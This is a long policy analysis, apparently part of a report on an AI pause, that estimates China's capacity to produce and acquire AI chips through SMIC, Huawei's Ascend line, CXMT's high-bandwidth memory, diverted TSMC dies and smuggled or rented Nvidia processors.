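Refusing to make chips works well against a customer that orders under its own name. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until American controls cut it off in late 2020. It then had to buy 4G-only phone processors from Qualcomm, and did not return to its own flagship design until late 2023, when SMIC could make it. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) give this history as background in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, their dissection of a newer Huawei chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

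A pause would probably require TSMC to refuse more than AI chips, because it still makes other kinds of chips for Chinese companies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also from SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report that TSMC makes phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, which reduces demand on SMIC. They believe Huawei also gets its network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC, through shell companies. If the coalition turned away every Chinese design, phones and AI would compete for the same Chinese wafers, and Beijing would have to decide which products to go without. TSMC would also lose customers.

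The coalition could also withhold the software that engineers use to design chips, but this would already be much less effective than it once was. Huawei has released several phone processors without access to the leading Western tools. In 2025 the United States briefly restricted design software for China much more broadly, then lifted the restrictions in less than two months as part of a deal over rare earths.

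### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC continued to make Huawei's AI dies even though Huawei was not officially a customer. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million dies over 2023 and 2024. Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million and blame poor customer screening.

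The dies are for Huawei's Ascend processors. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best processor in 2025, contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies could make about 1.45 million processors if Huawei had enough memory and lost none in packaging. According to its specifications, a 910C has about 80 percent of the computing speed of an H100. Researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, found 60 percent in practice. The diverted dies could therefore provide as much computing power as 0.9 to 1.2 million H100s.

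Yet the 2.9 million diverted dies were a tiny part of TSMC's business. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so if 80 percent worked, the order would take around 45,000 wafers. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across old and new technologies, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, so the diversion was equivalent to about one day's production. Screening that caught 99 percent of such orders would be a great improvement, but customer checks have to find orders that make up a very small share of production.

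There is no public count of the remaining dies. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI's model assumes that the stock is gone by the end of 2026. The stock can also be estimated roughly from shipments. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them the older 910B with a single die, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. Those processors would contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have used 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. At most 900,000 dies would then have been left at the start of 2026, unless SMIC made some of the dies in the shipped processors. Most of the remaining dies have probably been used since then. The loophole no longer adds much to Chinese production, but the processors made with those dies are still running.

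### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of China's capacity to make chips at 7 nanometres or better differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues projected that SMIC would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. But in February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the whole country's output below 20,000, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The bank UBS's estimate is closer to Nikkei's, at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for everything from 28 nanometres down, which includes chips that are much easier to make.

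Part of the gap may come from counting machines that are not yet in use. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but lacked the supporting equipment. He said the new machines might therefore not form production lines that year. An estimate based on purchases would then be too high, at least until the missing tools arrived. The coalition could exploit this kind of shortage, because a ban on one scarce tool can leave many others idle.

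China plans to produce far more wafers than it does now. Nikkei's sources describe a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and a further 500,000 by 2030. The shortage of supporting equipment makes the earlier target doubtful.

SMIC's accounts contain little information about AI processors. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, and its revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third. However, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, the AI-related products that Zhao credited for the latest increase were power, memory and controller chips. Liang and Li (2026) provide better evidence of scarcity in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, where they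 consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the quality of the designs.

The knowledge is also spreading to companies that controls on SMIC alone would not cover. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its two best processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry. Hua Hong has reportedly begun making 7-nanometre chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is adding two factories, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

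### From wafers to working processors

Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. If a wafer has D defects per square centimetre, the share of dies with none is

yield = e^(−D × die area)

Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Die size may explain why published yields for SMIC disagree. Hindustan Times reports 40 percent, close to the roughly 35 percent the same formula gives for the 400-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950. CSIS gives 20 percent, close to the roughly 18 percent the formula gives for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C. The match could be a coincidence, though, because the 70 percent is only an assumption.

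Chinese production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Processors finished in 2026 therefore started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. Any factory line that opens at the end of 2026 will produce no finished processors until the second half of 2027. Engineers also have to wait longer to learn whether a change has helped.

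The number of processors finished in a year is

wafers a month × 12 × share used for AI × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor × share that survive packaging

SemiAnalysis's figure is 45,000 wafers a month. If a third of them are for AI, that is 180,000 wafers a year. Each wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, for a total of 25.7 million. At a yield of 40 percent, 10.3 million of these dies work. An Ascend 950 needs two, so there are enough for 5.1 million processors. If a fifth fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, 4.1 million remain.

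| Change to the example | Processors a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.1 million |
| 20,000 wafers a month | 1.8 million |
| 80,000 wafers a month | 7.3 million |
| 20 percent yield | 2.1 million |
| 80 percent yield | 8.2 million |
| A tenth of wafers for AI | 1.2 million |
| All wafers for AI | 12.4 million |
| 665 mm² dies, with yield down to 22 percent | 1.3 million |
| 20,000 wafers, a tenth for AI, 20 percent yield | 0.27 million |

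The share of wafers allocated to AI processors is the easiest number for a government to change. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC has given Ascend dies a fairly small share because phone processors are smaller, yield better and make more money.

A wafer yields fewer working chips when the dies are larger, because fewer fit and more of them fail. On paper, a 910C delivers about 0.8 H100-equivalents and a 950 about 0.5, but the wafers in the example would yield about 2 million H100-equivalents as 950s and 1 million as 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason.

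Actual production is well below the example. Huawei's target for 2026 was about 750,000 units of the 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950. At 40 percent yield, that would take only 2,700 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC. Patel and colleagues argue that memory, not wafers, limits Huawei. But the 950PR probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of it would not explain the low target for that version. Timing explains some of the gap, because full-scale shipments were due only in the second half of the year. The yield may also be much worse than 40 percent. At 10 percent, the same target would take about 11,000 wafers a month, more than half of Nikkei's figure for China, which would help explain why fifteen designers were competing for the rest.

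Even the most pessimistic estimate in the table is nearly 140,000 H100-equivalents a year. If SMIC kept running and had memory to go with its dies, closing foreign foundries would not stop China's computing power from growing.

### How Chinese and American chips compare

McGuire compares the plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025, when the best American AI chip was about five times as fast as Huawei's best. The gap should widen to seventeen times by late 2027. Huawei's 2026 chips have lower rated speeds than its 910C. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies for Huawei's earlier chips. SMIC has since started making the 950, so China can now produce such chips without TSMC, though how many is less clear.

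Making more chips doesn't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in total computing power. In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 processors in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but the computing power it produces would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total to 2 percent. In McGuire's middle case, with half as many chips, it would fall to 1 percent. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026, less than 4 percent, is in the same range.

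Advertised speeds can make Huawei's chips look more competitive. Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, and repeats a claim that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. That claim relies on 4-bit arithmetic, which those Nvidia chips do not support. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for training, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100.

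During a pause, though, a holdout's total computing power matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's. Four million Ascend 950s would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, however many chips Nvidia made. McGuire's comparison therefore shows that China would lose a race, but it doesn't show that China couldn't train large models while others had stopped.

### How much further SMIC can shrink its circuits

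David Dai of Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further, referring to the limits of repeated exposure. A single exposure on an immersion machine can print lines no closer than about 72 nanometres apart. Doubling the lines with walls of film reduces that to 36 nanometres, and a second round reduces it to 18. Errors build up with each round, so a factory may be able to make smaller circuits but get too few working chips to justify them.

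The best evidence of how close SMIC is to that point comes from Ahmad and Wagner, who cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC makes it with a process named N+3, which it also uses for the Ascend 950. The lines in the lowest wiring layer are 32.5 nanometres apart, too close for one round of doubling, so SMIC must have used two. For the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, one round is just enough. The chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, a process from several generations ago that uses some EUV. By this measure N+3 is a 7-nanometre-class process, though some analysts call it 5-nanometre-class.

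SMIC has recently shrunk its circuits without EUV. Huawei's Kirin 9030 is about the same size as its predecessor, yet has an extra processor core, 50 percent more graphics units and larger memory caches. The smaller circuits haven't made the chip as efficient as Apple's. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's advantage comes partly from its designs and partly from newer TSMC processes.

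Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's first 5-nanometre generation, if SMIC used two rounds of doubling on more layers. They calculate that a further process could reach about 164 million by moving power lines to the back of the wafer. SMIC has not shown either process, and both would cost more and leave less room for error. Dai's claim is therefore probably too strong if taken literally, but it is much more plausible as a claim about what SMIC can do at a reasonable cost with its current tools.

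Smaller circuits will contribute little to Huawei's next AI processors. Huawei promises four times the performance of the 950 by 2028, but Epoch AI expects the move to N+4 to increase density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both use more wafers. The limit on shrinking makes each unit of computing more expensive but does not limit the total amount Huawei can produce.

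Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack layers of circuits, which it plans to do in Ascend processors from 2030. Stacking lowers yields further. With Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about half of two-layer stacks the size of a phone chip would work, but only about 1 percent of those measuring 800 square millimetres would. The machines that bond the layers are mostly free of export controls today. The main suppliers are Besi, in the Netherlands, and EV Group, in Austria, which is not one of the five supplier states. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own bonding machine in March 2026. If the coalition wants to use bonding machines as a chokepoint, it will need Austria's help and probably has only a few years to act.

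## High-bandwidth memory

SMIC's dies become AI processors only when a packaging company joins them to memory. Training normally requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies still make in small quantities and with heavy losses.

### Why ordinary memory is too slow

A processor stores a model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) in memory and fetches them for its calculations. When a language model generates text, the processor reads the parameters again for every token (a word or part of a word), along with a growing record of the text so far. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that processors doing this work spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

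According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C and Ascend 950PR each have 128 gigabytes of memory, but the 910C's HBM delivers 3.2 terabytes a second and the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6. Reading the whole memory once takes the 910C 40 milliseconds and the 950PR 80. If a model filled the memory, the 910C could therefore write at most 25 tokens a second for each user and the 950PR 12, however fast the chips calculate.

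Training now also involves generating a lot of text. In reinforcement learning, processors spend much of their time producing a model's many answers, and the model learns from the ones that score well.

HBM is fast because it has so many connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that earned most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024 data lines. Each carries up to 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. A circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the packaging company mounts the memory and processor on an interposer, a slab, usually of silicon, with very fine wiring. The wires must also be short, so the company places the memory right at the edge of the computing die. Space there is scarce, so memory makers stack memory chips on top of each other.

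### Building a stack

High-bandwidth memory is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Etching machines cut narrow holes deep into the DRAM wafer, and other machines fill them with copper to carry power and data between layers. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to tens of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), which exposes the ends of the copper. It adds tiny solder bumps to both sides and cuts the wafer into dies.

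A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die. The copper connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine must place each die within a few micrometres of its target. Samsung and Micron press the dies on with heat, one layer at a time. SK Hynix uses a faster method, which melts the solder for the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound.

Thin dies warp and crack easily, and one bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has the same chance of success, then

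stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of memory dies)

| Yield per layer | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

Real stacks do worse than this, because small tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve.

In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that only 35 percent of the dies that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, produces for HBM3 pass their tests before stacking. If CXMT stacked dies without testing them, only about one eight-die stack in 4,400 would contain no bad dies. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70 percent of CXMT's eight-die stacks made from tested dies work, so about 25 percent of all the dies end up in a working stack. A stack yield of 70 percent implies a yield of about 96 percent per layer. At that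 rate, 59 percent of twelve-die stacks would work, and the share of all dies that end up in a working stack would fall to about 20 percent.

### Three suppliers and one month's notice

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Samsung's share was only 21 percent a quarter earlier. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports Bernstein's estimate, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The ranking hardly matters to a coalition, because the South Korean and US governments could together close the legal market.

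The three companies currently lose little by refusing Chinese customers. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that demand was overwhelming supply. A pause could change this, because if developers in the coalition's countries stopped buying processors for large training runs, the memory makers would lose orders and China would be an obvious replacement customer.

The United States has barred all three manufacturers from selling advanced HBM to China since December 2024. Patel and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. China had expected the rule for months and obtained about 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million shipped in the weeks between announcement and enforcement. A coalition that announced a wider cut-off in advance would probably set off a similar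 rush.

Epoch AI estimates how much of that stock remained at the start of 2026. At 16 gigabytes each, the 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of this, or 166 million gigabytes, and that a fifth of processors fail in packaging. On that basis, the 910,000 Ascends that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, though smuggled memory replaced some of this. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C processors, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026.

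Some foreign HBM still reaches China. The ban covered loose stacks but not memory mounted on a processor slow enough to export legally. Intermediaries exploited this by mounting HBM on chips that did not work, and buyers in China then removed the memory. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the main route of this kind had closed, but in June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices and partners in third countries. Reuters' sources say memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Nobody has a reliable figure for the quantity. Epoch AI estimates it from unusually high revenue at two distributors, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

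### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI published its study after Huawei presented its plans for future processors at a 2026 engineering conference. The study estimates how much memory Huawei can obtain from each source, calculates how many processors that memory can supply, and converts the total to H100-equivalents. The computing power on each line of the table is calculated from the processor's rated speed.

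| Memory, 2026 | Processor | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million processors in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the edge of the uncertainty range. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This gives Epoch AI's Huawei total only limited independent support, because half of that total is a reported Huawei target for the 950PR and not an estimate of available memory.

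For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will go from processing 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished processor, and that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. Under these assumptions, Huawei's output reaches just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Nvidia produces more than twenty times as much as Huawei.

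The 1 percent figure leaves out processors with slower Chinese memory, which supply about three times as much computing power in 2026 as those with Chinese HBM. If the coalition had stopped every foreign HBM stack from reaching Huawei's 2026 processors, Huawei would have lost about 380,000 H100-equivalents and kept about 500,000.

Epoch AI also assumes that HBM will limit production through 2028, so its figures would be too high if computing dies or packaging ran short first. The choice of unit affects the result too. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

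Software reduces the useful output further. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend processors, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei tries to make up for slow processors by connecting more of them. Its newest system links 8,192 processors, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but Huawei's processors cannot all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the system's performance.

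Epoch AI also tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. It would raise Huawei's output elevenfold, to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

### From scarce memory to slow processors

Epoch AI expects memory to limit Huawei less over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap in computing power of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap would shrink to 11 times because CXMT expands and its yields improve. The gap in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times as Nvidia's processors pull further ahead, leaving a combined gap of about 100 times. Huawei's main disadvantage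 would then be shifting from memory supply to processor speed.

Huawei's output would still grow, because Chinese HBM could support about eight times as much computing power in 2028 as in 2026. Huawei could also pair more computing dies with each gigabyte of HBM, as Nvidia may do, but it would need more wafers from SMIC.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher and deliberately optimistic. It assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM, which is about 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch expects at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Another forecast puts Chinese DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, and Huawei has not published the specifications of the processor involved. But even 6 million H100-equivalents, half of the low estimate, would be nearly seven times Huawei's total output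 in 2026.

### CXMT's progress

DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that HBM3 was delayed to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die stacks consistently and suggested that it might skip HBM3 altogether.

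At the end of August 2026, The Information reported that CXMT had already started making HBM3E in small quantities (Reuters, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as "risk production", a trial run before the process is fully qualified. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand production.

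In late October, Reuters' two anonymous sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT nevertheless expected to begin limited production within two months. The yield is poor but slightly better than Wang and colleagues had expected. They had estimated 25 percent for HBM3, which is easier to make, and predicted less for HBM3E. CXMT is still at least a generation behind, because Samsung already sells HBM4.

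A holdout could tolerate low yields if it had enough wafers. At a 25 percent yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as it would at SK Hynix's yield. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's capacity to grow from about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, and to 500,000 in 2028. The factories that CXMT is building or negotiating could raise its capacity past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

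By revenue, however, CXMT has only 9 percent of the DRAM market, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), and Counterpoint Research expects that share to shrink as Korean companies ship HBM4. But these figures reflect the high price of HBM more than any shortage of Chinese wafers.

CXMT has little commercial reason to make HBM. Ordinary DRAM earns higher margins and gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for its July 2026 listing contains no HBM project. But Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM, and it would push harder if the country were cut off. If CXMT switched just under a third of its end-2026 capacity to HBM, it would reach the HBM capacity forecast for 2028 two years early. It could also afford the equipment, having earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

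The equipment is harder to get. A factory can't turn an ordinary DRAM line into an HBM line without machines to etch holes and fill them with copper, and *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies these machines as the main bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, American export controls restrict the machines that fill the holes and the etchers made by the American firm Lam Research, but not the etchers made by its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. The controls leave most machines for cutting dies, attaching carriers and inspecting bonds unrestricted. CXMT also stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024, and as of September 2025 the US government had not put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

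A dispute in South Korea suggests that withholding maintenance could also work. In April 2025 Hanmi, which supplied most of the industry's HBM bonding machines, withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix after SK Hynix ordered from a competitor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* estimates that without them SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months or even weeks. SK Hynix placed a small order and the engineers returned, so the estimate was not tested. CXMT would be less vulnerable, because older bonders can do the same job, though more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Chinese toolmakers are developing machines for HBM assembly and that some are already shipping them.

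### Huawei's own memory and designs without HBM

Huawei announced in 2025 that it would offer two types of HBM of its own design. It has no memory factory and has not said who makes them. Tom's Hardware describes the memory on the Ascend 950PR as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The Ascend's memory bandwidth is low, and in a purported photograph of the processor the memory seems to be too far from the computing dies to be HBM. CXMT may have made the memory, possibly to a custom design.

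XMC is the other likely supplier of Huawei's HBM, with SJSemi doing the packaging. Since February 2024, XMC has been building a line to make 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but nobody has confirmed that it is producing anything. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore includes some memory that may not exist. If Huawei keeps its suppliers secret, controls on named companies could miss them, so the coalition would need rules that cover all of China.

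Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which needs less bandwidth than writing answers because the processor can handle many tokens each time it reads the parameters. The first stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, also handles many tokens at once, so a holdout could probably do some of it on processors with slower memory. Slower memory would hinder reinforcement learning more. Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for the reinforcement learning of leading models, or for serving them on a large scale.

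Huawei doesn't seem to regard slow memory as a long-term solution. It plans to raise bandwidth to 14.4 terabytes a second with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, which would require memory between HBM3E and HBM4. CXMT would have to improve quickly to supply that memory. If CXMT fell behind, Huawei could still produce more processors like the 950PR and accept that they would do some jobs badly.

### When denial would weaken

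Restricting HBM is probably the coalition's most effective way at present to limit production of new Chinese training processors. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to increase production. CXMT's decision to produce HBM3E at such low yields also suggests a severe shortage. Competition for SMIC's wafers shows that memory is not the only limit, but more wafers alone would not give Huawei more processors with HBM.

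The coalition has already used most of its power over HBM, because it banned sales two years ago. It could still stop the smuggling, close the loophole for memory mounted on other chips, and restrict the remaining tools for making HBM. Restricting the tools would have the most lasting effect and would depend mainly on Japan. Memory faults are also the most common cause of failure in AI processors, so a holdout short of HBM would struggle to replace processors that wear out.

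Denying HBM should have the most effect in 2027, after Huawei has used up its foreign stock and before CXMT produces much HBM. On Epoch AI's figures, the effect would weaken noticeably during 2028, and by 2030 denial might do little to limit Chinese output. Tighter tool controls could delay this decline by slowing the conversion of DRAM lines, while a government order to convert them sooner could speed it up. Even under denial in 2027, China could keep adding hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year with slower memory.

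## Chips already held, smuggled or rented

Under a cut-off, China would still have the chips it already holds, plus any it could make. The coalition could not take back the existing chips, and it would struggle to stop smugglers from bringing in more. It would have a better chance of cutting off Chinese companies' access to the large numbers of chips they rent in other countries.

### The stock at the end of 2025

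The most complete public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies obtained from each source and converts them to H100-equivalents by their rated speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | company reports |
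| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | simulation based on known cases |
| Total in China | 1.8 million | | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | simulation based on known data centres |

About 1.5 million H20s provide nearly half of the legally imported computing power. Each calculates at 15 percent of an H100's speed, but the H20 has unusually fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, may outperform the H100 at running finished models. Counting these chips in H100-equivalents therefore understates what they can do in work that generates a lot of text, including reinforcement learning.

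The unit probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends, many of them built with the dies diverted from TSMC, supply about 700,000 of the 904,000. DeepSeek found that the 910C reached 60 percent of an H100's speed in practice. If that figure held for all 910Cs, the total would fall by about 110,000. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Epoch AI, 2025) adds that Chinese chips have many defects and are scattered among developers, which makes large training runs harder. A government determined to defy a pause could pool the scattered chips.

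The figure for smuggled chips is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with 660,000 brings the stock in China to about 2 million chips.

Other evidence suggests a similar size. A companion article from ChinaTalk estimates how many chips Chinese AI companies need for the work they do. Its total of 2.8 million, including rented chips, matches the total from counting chips, though its author admits to more guesswork. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gives the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaFLOP per second, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the speech refers to 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent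 of the world's leading AI chips by computing power, excluding smuggled ones. That would be a little over a million H100-equivalents, but it adds little support because ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an earlier estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so the forecast equals 800,000 H100s, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Grunewald expected about 60 percent of this computing power to come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from Huawei's Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips or Ascends made illegally abroad. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so China would import about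 480,000 H200s under this forecast.

The legal route opened on schedule in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, began to consider H200 sales to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). More companies had licences by then, but Li (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026) called deliveries negligible.

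Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the permitted place was Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

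By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping without explanation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says this sum may include chips other than the H200. At about $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 cannot have been part of that quarter's sales, and it is unclear who owns them.

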